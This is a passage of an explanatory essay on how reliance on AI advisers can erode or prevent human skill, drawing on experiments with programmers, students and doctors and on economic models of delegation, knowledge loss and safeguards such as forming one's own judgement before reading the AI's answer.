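Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, imagines a defender of AI asking "who cares if more cancer is identified". That is a fair question if doctors find more with AI than they did before they had it, since patients are then better off even if the doctors' own skill has declined. In Poland, doctors using AI apparently found less than before, 25.3% against 28.4%, though the change in patients may be the reason. A clinic that uses this defence has to compare its results with AI to its results before AI was introduced. If it compares them only to the same doctors' current results without AI, a decline in the doctors' skill makes the software look better.

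Van de Sande and colleagues argue that institutions need to preserve the abilities people require when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". These can amount to much less than the full original skill. The dizzy woman's doctor can safely forget the usual dose of a blood-pressure tablet if she can look it up in a second. But she needs to remember that a slow bleed also causes dizziness, because otherwise she would have no reason to look at the blood test when the AI blames the tablet.

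## Whether learners still acquire the skill

Most doctors now in practice learned to find the cause of a patient's dizziness, such as a slow bleed, before chatbots existed, but their students may consult an AI adviser about every dizzy patient. Such a student could finish her training with an excellent record and still be unable to find the cause alone. Researchers have looked for this never-skilling mainly in programmers, schoolchildren and paid volunteers, who can learn something and take a test on it within hours or weeks.

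### How help can improve the work and reduce the learning

Suppose a trainee sees 100 dizzy patients in a year and suggests a cause for each to her supervisor. Working alone, she gets 60 right, and the supervisor corrects her on the other 40. If she copies the answers of an AI that gets 90 right, her work is much better, but the supervisor corrects her on only ten. She also loses practice on the 60 patients she would have got right. Recalling the possible causes and choosing between them would have strengthened her memory of those causes.

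Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is how well she can do the task later. *Making things hard on yourself, but in a good way* (Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, 2011) describes "desirable difficulties", such as testing oneself instead of rereading, which make practice harder but improve later memory. Whether an AI's help reduces learning depends on which effort it removes. An AI that supplies the answer removes a desirable difficulty. But a trainee doctor who spends ten minutes hunting for a dizzy patient's blood test in a badly designed records system learns nothing about dizziness, and an AI that found it for her would give her more time to think about the diagnosis.

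### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other functions run. All had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

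According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

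The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. While working, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user ran into one. The group without AI also ran into more errors involving Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin suggest that these programmers learned to recognise such errors by fixing them. They had not planned the breakdown by type of question in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But recognising errors is the skill that someone overseeing AI-written code needs most.

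Some difficulties that AI removes teach learners nothing about the task. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot study, programmers without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, and the AI group was clearly faster. They gave everyone syntax hints in the main study, and most of that speed advantage disappeared.

From screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
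|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

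The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The lowest scorers were also the slowest, so they did not trade learning for speed. People who copied the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, which suggests that the effort that helped was thinking.

The programmers chose how to use the AI, however, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable. A manager who told everyone to ask such questions might see much less improvement than the table suggests. The programmers also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio thoroughly. People who need a skill for their job have more reason to learn it, though many also work to deadlines.

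Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experienced professionals can therefore also fail to acquire a skill when the work is unfamiliar. Greengrass makes a similar point about medicine, where a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case and so still be a learner in it.

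Coding tools have changed a great deal since GPT-4o, and agents now write and test whole programs with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because people no longer have to work out what to ask. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

### Giving up sooner

The colonoscopy studies could not separate lost skill from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured effort more directly by giving people a button to skip a problem. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, about half could use GPT-5 for a series of problems, while the rest worked alone. For the fractions, the AI already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and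 copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Each session took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Final three problems | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: after AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions, first experiment: no AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment: after AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
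| Fractions, second experiment: no AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading: after AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading: no AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and about half of the difference came from problems they skipped. The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the others. In the second experiment the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand and used those scores instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

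In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The low score among people who asked for answers may be partly due to differences that existed before the experiment. People in the AI group who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the group that never had it. Not using the AI can hardly explain that lead, since the other group had not used it either, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start.

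Most adults learned fractions at school and cannot forget them in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised about a dozen similar problems and got used to the effort, while many of the AI users had done neither. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also change how long people expect a task to take, so that unaided work feels harder afterwards. If that expectation lasted, it could discourage practice for years. But the researchers tested people immediately, so the effect may fade within the hour. Participants' pay also did not depend on solving the problems, whereas a trainee treating a patient has a much better reason to persist.

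How often learners ask for help may matter less than how much they think before asking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and end. For 20 minutes in between, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, for the position of one object. One group lost 0.1 points per request and the other lost 0.18.

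The third group, which had no access to help, improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute from beginning to end. The group offered expensive help improved by 1.66, and the group offered cheap help by 1.32. These differences are in the expected order but statistically weak. By the end the three groups were equally accurate, but the group offered cheap help was slower.

Once the researchers had accounted for initial ability, the share of time a learner spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. Someone who asks for a position immediately and someone who first thinks about the puzzle for two minutes both make one request, but only the second has practised. The researchers estimate that each additional minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the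 end. The statistical interval for this relationship only just excludes zero, and people who think for longer may be keener to improve. The result agrees with the programming experiment, where several people used AI heavily and still learned.

Wu and colleagues also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it predicted. A supervisor who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work is likely to overrate the trainee in the same way.

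### Answers and tutoring

A tutor that gives hints should leave students more of the useful effort than a chatbot that gives answers. Bastani and colleagues compared the two in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with about a thousand high school students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Oreopoulos and Low note in *One Click Away* (2026) that a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Students with this version also did much better on the practice problems, but their exam results were not clearly better than those of students who had practised without AI.

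Learners can also do the whole task themselves and have an AI judge the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

In schools, much depends on what the teacher does. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons, in a mode that guides students towards an answer. The teacher set the goals and opening questions, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Students rarely focused on getting answers, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

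These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside organisation wrote and administered, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more, and Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the devices, the work in pairs or the structured discussions. Google says that the intervention was not a technological fix and that the teachers were essential.

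Oreopoulos and Low's own trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's online lessons and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which is designed to withhold answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as expected from Khan Academy without the AI. The typical student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Withholding answers can preserve the effort students learn from, but it doesn't ensure that they make that effort. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, referring to its use as a tutor.

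University students have benefited when their own instructors decided how to use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59), measured mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. These exams test unaided skill better than grades that may include coursework.

Two smaller comparisons also favour AI tutors. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students who were preparing for an exam with money at stake. AI tutoring improved their learning without reducing the effort they put into reading. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but it counted differences of up to 0.25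 standard deviations as equivalent, which is almost the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

AI can help people learn, but calling a system a tutor does not guarantee that it will. In the successful classroom trials, teachers decided what students would do with the AI. A clinic usually gives a trainee an AI adviser to help diagnose patients, and nobody may have decided how the trainee should learn from the adviser.

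### Medical trainees

There is very little direct evidence about never-skilling in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study of skill after AI exposure, and it involved experienced colonoscopists, not trainees. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors were no better after losing the software than before they had it. Doctors would probably learn something from so many procedures, so this could be a sign of never-skilling. But the trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, and its results are also compatible with a real improvement.

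Most medical trials have tested AI as a teacher. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomised trials of training in simulated clinical settings. AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgery and other invasive procedures, where the software can track the trainee's actions and give feedback. The review found no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software averaged 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The trial was too small to show whether the software taught as well as the expert.

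None of this shows what happens when the AI does the trainee's work. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a trainee surgeon planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, she would interpret the scans, examine the patient and propose a plan, which a senior surgeon would then challenge. If an AI immediately classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, she may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them herself.

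Even if an overseer only has to verify plans, practice at verifying may not be enough training. People can often recognise a bad plan that they could not have improved, but most of the severe errors in the Stanford cases were omissions. A trainee who has only ever checked plans will find these hardest to notice, because the missing step does not appear in the plan.

Cottingham (2026, *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*) reports a proposal by Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School and colleagues that never-skilling happens in three ways. A student may never develop clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. She may also not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, or become unable to monitor her own reasoning and notice when she is unsure. A medical school that tested only clinical knowledge could miss the last two, both of which matter for oversight.

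Liu proposes that students show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool, and then practise finding and correcting its errors. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests that access should perhaps wait until trainees have basic clinical competence. Laurah Turner's team at the University of Cincinnati introduced its first AI application for a clinical skills course in 2022, and students there now do AI exercises from their first year. These approaches are partly compatible, since a student who interviews a simulated patient still has to do the reasoning herself, but they conflict more over tools that provide the diagnosis.

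A rule that learners wait before using AI would also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the rule more explicit. Medical students have more to lose by cheating, but they have phones and spend years studying in private. A school could more easily keep AI out of an exam than out of all that study, and students who expected an exam without AI would have a reason to practise for it.

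### From an hour to a career

The short experiments show that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it than they would have alone. Because the researchers assigned AI at random, weaker learners choosing to use it cannot alone explain the difference in average scores. But Shen and Tamkin tested people within about an hour, on one software library, and people have many more chances to learn over a career.

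Programmers who use Trio every week may eventually meet the errors they avoided on the first day, especially where the AI fails, and catch up. AI may also let a trainee see more cases. If she learned 60% as much from each case but saw twice as many, she would learn 20% more in a year. In the programming experiment, the time saved was far too small to make up for the lower scores, but it could be enough on other tasks.

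The losses could also accumulate. Someone who half understands fractions will struggle with algebra, and a trainee who has not learned the common causes of dizziness will struggle to recognise an unusual one. If she also comes to dislike working unaided, she will practise less and find it even harder. We cannot learn from an hour-long experiment whether learners more often catch up or fall behind.

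Observing people for longer creates a different problem, because it is hard to tell whether AI caused the changes observed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in practice style between cohorts of people learning a skill at an elite level. The shift is consistent with AI-assisted practice, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show AI was the cause. Cohorts also differ in who joins them and why. To measure the effect on careers, hospitals could randomly assign new trainees to different rules for using AI over several years, and regularly test them all without it on the same recorded cases. The AI would be several generations out of date by the time the results arrived, but the hospitals would know whether early losses of skill last.

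If younger doctors are not learning to diagnose, their experienced colleagues can hide the problem. A doctor who qualified at 26 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, will turn 65 in 2061. Until then, hospitals will have some doctors who learned to diagnose without it, though fewer each year, and they can catch mistakes that younger colleagues miss. The automated plants Bainbridge described relied on their former manual operators in the same way.

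How much the next generation's skill matters depends partly on how good the AI becomes. Suppose it is 92% accurate and makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. Doctors who correct half of them leave 40, while doctors who never learned to diagnose well and correct only a fifth leave 64. If the AI is 99% accurate, it makes 10 errors, of which the first group leaves five and the second leaves eight. With an AI that good, a hospital might sensibly stop asking every doctor to check every recommendation.

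A hospital that relied on AI for diagnosis would still need some people who could diagnose without it, so that they could audit it. If experienced doctors become rusty, the hospital can have them practise, but if nobody on the staff ever learned to diagnose without AI, it would have to find someone able to teach the skill and spend years training people from the beginning.

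## Why individuals and employers let skill run down

A hospital that will later need doctors who can diagnose without AI has a reason to keep its current doctors practising that skill. But practice takes time now, and the benefit comes years later and may go to another hospital. Economists have recently started to model this problem. An older theory is that employers want their staff to be less skilled.

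### Deskilled jobs and deskilled people

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers take the skill out of jobs to cut wages and gain control. If only one hour of a machinist's eight-hour day needs a machinist's skill, an employer who splits up the work can pay the skilled rate for that hour and a lower rate for the other seven. Managers also learn how the job works, so workers can no longer use knowledge that only they have to set their own pace. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Critics replied that managers often need the cooperation of skilled staff, and that new technology creates skilled jobs as well as destroying them.

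Braverman was mainly describing jobs that demand less skill, rather than people who have less of it. A doctor who moves from diagnosing patients to approving routine prescription renewals has a less skilled job right away, but she can still diagnose. By contrast, the accountants whose employer withdrew their software had forgotten how to do tasks that were still part of their job.

Oversight fails when a job still requires a skill that the person doing it has lost. Most employers seem more likely to lose this kind of skill through decisions about other things than to run it down on purpose. The wish to cut wages does not explain the loss well, because a hospital that pays a doctor to catch an AI adviser's mistakes saves nothing on her salary if she becomes unable to catch them. The wish for control explains a little more, because a doctor who can't work without the hospital's software is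 in a weaker position to reject it, but the hospital then depends on the software's supplier.

### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she would probably choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

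In their model, the boss chooses how much effort to spend on learning about the options. Let *E* be the chance that she learns enough to choose the best one, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* on average. If the subordinate always has a proposal, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*αB*

minus the cost of her effort. Becoming informed therefore gains her (1 − *α*)*B*. If the subordinate is an AI adviser whose proposals are worth 80% of the best option, a doctor gains 20% of *B* by investigating a case herself. If they are worth 99%, she gains 1%. A doctor who investigates one case in ten has real authority over that case, and the AI has it over the other nine, though she signs all ten.

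Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. This helps with human staff, who have less reason to look for good ideas when they expect the boss to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always have overloaded bosses. Software doesn't work harder when it is less likely to be overruled, so a hospital that overloads the doctor who checks its AI loses some oversight without gaining this benefit.

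However, the doctor also works for the hospital, and she may stop investigating if the AI will decide the case anyway. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), modelled an employer that can give a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the employer wants, but the person has to put in effort to learn what each option is worth. An employer that needs that effort is more likely to give the person the decision. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the underlying risk that people will "fall asleep at the wheel".

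A hospital would find it hard to justify to patients buying a worse AI to keep its doctors attentive, but it could get some of the same effect by leaving certain decisions to doctors even where the AI is slightly better. Both models describe how hard someone tries on a single decision, with her ability held fixed. In practice, her ability next year depends partly on how much she delegates this year.

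### Skill as a stock

We can treat skill as a stock that practice maintains and delegation depletes, like the water in a leaking tank. Let *c* be the chance that a doctor catches and corrects an AI error, as in the override formula, and let *u* be the share of her work that she does unaided. Suppose that she loses a tenth of *c* each year through forgetting, and that practice restores part of what she lacks:

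change in *c* over a year = 0.4*u*(1 − *c*) − 0.1*c*

Her skill settles where the gain equals the loss, at

*c* = 0.4*u* / (0.1 + 0.4*u*)

If she does everything unaided, *c* settles at 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. The table shows what happens if she starts there and then delegates some of her work.

| Share of work done unaided | *c* after 1 year | *c* after 5 years | *c* after 10 years | Where *c* settles |
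|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

After one year, a manager could hardly tell a doctor who does 25% of her work unaided from one who does 5%, but in the long run the first is three times as likely to catch an error. Each further cut in practice also does more harm. Cutting unaided work from 100% to 50% eventually lowers a doctor's chance of catching an error by 13 percentage points, while cutting it from 25% to 5% lowers that chance by 33 points, to 17%. A trainee who starts with no skill and does 5% of her work unaided eventually improves to the same 17%.

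These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the model, three years of doing half the work unaided lowers *c* from 0.80 to 0.71. The Japanese colonoscopy centre had AI in half its rooms for three years, and its doctors' unaided detection showed no clear decline, so the model may overstate the loss for that skill. If forgetting removed only a fiftieth of the skill each year, *c* for a doctor who did 5% of her work unaided would settle at 0.50 instead of 0.17. The model also assumes that using the AI teaches her nothing, although several of Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned a good deal by asking an AI questions.

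### How each step can pay when the total does not

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 cases a year and the AI gets 50 of them wrong. On her unaided cases, she works out her own answer before opening the AI's, which adds six minutes per case. Doing this for every case would take 100 hours a year, or $10,000 of her time at $100 an hour. Each AI mistake she misses does $500 of harm on average.

Her clinic now cuts her unaided work from 100% to 95%, which saves $500 a year. Over the first year, the cut lowers *c* by 0.02 × (1 − *c*), so she misses an extra 1 − *c* mistakes out of 50. When *c* is 0.80, that is a fifth of a mistake, or $100 of harm. If the clinic makes the same cut later, when *c* has fallen to 0.20, the first-year harm is $400. The first-year harm is always less than the $500 saved, so a manager who judges each cut by the following year's results will approve all of them, even if she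 counts every dollar of harm to patients.

After 19 such cuts, the doctor does 5% of her work unaided and the clinic saves $9,500 a year. But once her skill settles at 0.17, she misses about 42 of the 50 mistakes instead of 10, which does about $15,800 of extra harm a year. Even if the clinic made all the cuts at once, the extra harm each year would not exceed the saving until the eighth year. By then the manager may have moved on, and people may not connect a missed diagnosis with an earlier decision to save six minutes.

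Taking a long view would not solve the problem if the clinic bears only part of the harm. Suppose each missed mistake costs the clinic $100 in complaints and repeat visits, and costs patients the other $400. The clinic's share of the long-run harm is then about $3,200 a year, much less than it saves. Looking only at the long run, it would do best to keep about 10% of the work unaided, compared with about 54% if it bore all the harm.

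The answer also depends on how many mistakes the AI makes. If it made 10 a year instead of 50, the same loss of skill would do only $3,200 of harm in total, and delegating 95% of the work would be worthwhile even counting patients' losses. On these figures, delegating that much does net harm only if the AI makes more than about 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases.

A doctor's loss of skill affects her future employers and her trainees as well as her patients. She takes her skill with her when she changes jobs, so a hospital that pays for her practice may be training her for a competitor. Her trainees learn less if she can no longer explain how to reach a diagnosis without the AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI depend on experts who learned to judge its answers by doing the work themselves, and that fewer people are now developing the skill to replace them. An employer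 can hire such an expert without having to train her successor.

### Models of managers and workers

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model how a fully informed decision-maker would manage a worker's skill. In their model, AI brings one gain that is the same for every user and another that grows with the user's skill. The worker's skill moves towards a level set by the share of work she does without AI, so the skill of an analyst who uses AI half the time eventually falls to half its potential.

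Caosun and Aral consider an AI tool that benefits novices and experts equally. With one set of values in their formulas, the best policy is to give the AI an eighth of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, but the worker's skill then fades. After about seven years output drops below its original level, and it eventually settles 1.6% below that level. The decision-maker knows all this in advance and still adopts the tool, because for her the early gains outweigh a small permanent loss later. Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*.

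This choice is not unfair to a worker who makes it for herself, since she also enjoys the early gains. In the *augmentation trap*, someone else makes the choice, and the worker ends up worse off over her whole career than if AI had never arrived. One cause is that a manager may plan over a shorter period than the worker. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives the AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would have given it 14%. Her skill ends up 14% lower than she would have chosen. The other cause is that her skill may be valuable to her outside the firm, and a firm that considers only its own output ignores that value. For example, an engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to protect her skill than one in a company town, but such a firm doesn't take this into account.

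Workers' skills can also diverge in the model. If AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones, the unskilled workers use it more, learn less and come to need it even more, while their skilled colleagues keep practising. In one example, where full potential is a skill level of 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill and those who start above it reach full potential. This threshold is higher when the manager has a shorter horizon, so a slightly more impatient manager could cause a worker who would otherwise have started just above it to lose all their skill.

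These stark results depend on strong assumptions. At the learning rate that Caosun and Aral use in most of their examples, a person who uses AI for half her work loses about 30% of her skill in three years, which is even less like what happened in Japan. They do cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expert judgement gradually declined after they started using AI. But the learning rate is still an assumption, so it is safe to conclude that mismatched incentives can make a worker worse off, but not that they usually do.

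*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the idea to whole organisations. The manager sees lower wage costs, while the organisation loses adaptability over the careers of its senior staff. She reasons correctly from the figures she has, which are all favourable, but they omit this loss because "the account in which it would appear does not exist." A hospital, for example, records its monthly spending on doctors' time but not how well they would diagnose without AI.

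In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model workers who choose their own effort and mostly ignore its effect on their future skill. In this model, better AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower the average. For example, if skilled workers produce 12 units and unskilled ones 6, and 80% of workers are skilled, the average is 10.8. If AI raises output to 13 and 8, but workers try less hard and eventually only 40% are skilled, the average falls to 10. The average falls only when skill decays fast enough. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect this with advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new software library, and think it unlikely with basic skills that people barely forget.

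They also find that a more capable AI can lower output if it fails as often as before. Workers have to decide how hard to try before they know whether the AI has failed, and the more it does when it works, the less they prepare for its failures. Skilled workers who can recognise a failure save their effort for those cases and get practice from them. Unskilled workers can't tell when the AI has failed, so they may make little effort in any case and never learn to recognise failures. This is another reason why people who start with an advantage could pull further ahead.

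In this model, a worker who controls her own use of AI can therefore harm herself. In Caosun and Aral's model, such a worker never falls into the trap, but they assume that she foresees the loss. Real workers may not, especially if their results stay good while the AI is running. Aouad and colleagues report that output can fall even when workers look ahead, so better foresight would not prevent every decline.

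### Losing knowledge that everyone shares

When a programmer works out why a rare error occurs and posts the answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, thousands of strangers may benefit. She gains little from posting it, since her own program already works. If an AI fixes the error for her, she loses almost nothing, but other people go without the answer she would have posted.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of loss. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to try. An AI that gives accurate advice about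 the particular case improves today's decisions, but people then make less effort to learn and so add less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, and the next generation tries even less.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, long-run welfare can rise at first and then fall as the AI becomes more accurate. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears, and accurate advice about individual cases becomes worthless because nobody knows enough to use it. They call this *knowledge collapse*. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, because they preserve more knowledge from the same effort.

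The worst case depends on the assumptions that knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge, and that each generation lives for one period and cares only about its own results. The basic version also assumes that the AI adds nothing to general knowledge, though AI systems already help scientists design new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that generates some knowledge, they find that the stock of general knowledge can still shrink but no longer reaches zero.

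A self-reinforcing collapse also requires people to respond very strongly to incentives, cutting their effort by more than 4% when its benefit drops by 1%. If they respond less strongly, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of knowledge, but there is no tipping point below which knowledge drains away by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that medicine may be safer in this respect, because professional standards force everyone to learn a minimum amount. That protection would weaken if students met the standards by having AI do the work.

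Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations of people in the model are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that adding them would change the central results. Senior doctors do teach juniors, and a hospital can draw on them for decades. But if the juniors learn too little to teach others later, this only delays the loss of skill. The objection is therefore strongest where older experts can persuade younger people to keep learning.

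The evidence so far is limited. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Some of the missing posts may have been routine questions already answered on the site, so the decline does not show how much new knowledge was lost. The appraisal concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed and recommends measuring how strongly effort responds to incentives.

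If the model is right, its policy implications are drastic. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, governments would temporarily ban agentic AI until public knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. Patients would deliberately be given worse advice for the sake of later generations. Such a policy is hard to justify when the case for it depends on a response to incentives that nobody has measured, particularly since better sharing of knowledge helps in the same model without making anyone's advice worse.

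Others have modelled a decline in human reasoning itself. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) adapt equations from research on ageing so that AI can strengthen or weaken the links between reasoning and acquired knowledge. Under some conditions, the model no longer has a healthy, stable state. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". Most of the long-run losses in these models have the same status, because they follow from assumptions that only measurements of people can confirm.

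### The case for letting some skills go

People have always given up old skills to specialise in new ones. Few programmers can write the machine code that their programs turn into, and making all of them practise it would leave less time for designing software. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, yet, as Margondai and colleagues point out, few people think literacy has made us less intelligent. They also cite a pooled analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that relying on machines generally makes people's thinking worse, though it doesn't prove that technology protects anyone, because people whose minds are already failing may stop using computers.

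The economic models also allow for this. Caosun and Aral give data entry as an example of work where full automation is better in the long run, and experienced doctors using diagnostic AI as an example where partial use is better. These are illustrations rather than findings, but they follow from the same equations as the trap. If the AI does the work well enough, the gain exceeds the value of the lost skill. But if the AI's value depends heavily on the user's judgement, she has good reason to maintain that judgement while using the AI.

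Unaided practice can also harm patients directly. In the clinic example, the doctor worked out her own answer before opening the AI's, so practice only took extra time. Suppose instead that when she practises unaided, patients get her answer alone, and that she is right 85% of the time and the AI 95%. If she does 5% of her work unaided, her patients suffer about 47 uncorrected mistakes a year, including both hers and the AI's. If she does 25% unaided, she catches half of the AI's mistakes instead of a sixth, but makes so many more of her own that the total rises to 56. Even ignoring the time practice takes, the share of unaided work that minimises mistakes on these figures is only about 7%.

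That would raise the risk of a mistake from about 4% to 15% for the extra patients in the unaided group so that the doctor could protect other patients, most of whom she has not yet met.

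## Which safeguards keep human oversight real

A doctor can practise her own judgement without exposing patients to her unaided mistakes if she works out her answer first, then reads the AI's before acting. Medical educators often recommend this order. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus puts it as "Do the work first, consult AI second." The order might also reduce complacency, because a doctor who has already written "possible bleed" is more likely to notice if the AI mentions only the blood-pressure tablet and not a bleed.

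### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they wrote their diagnoses, evidence and next steps, then pasted these and the case into the system. The system gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both.

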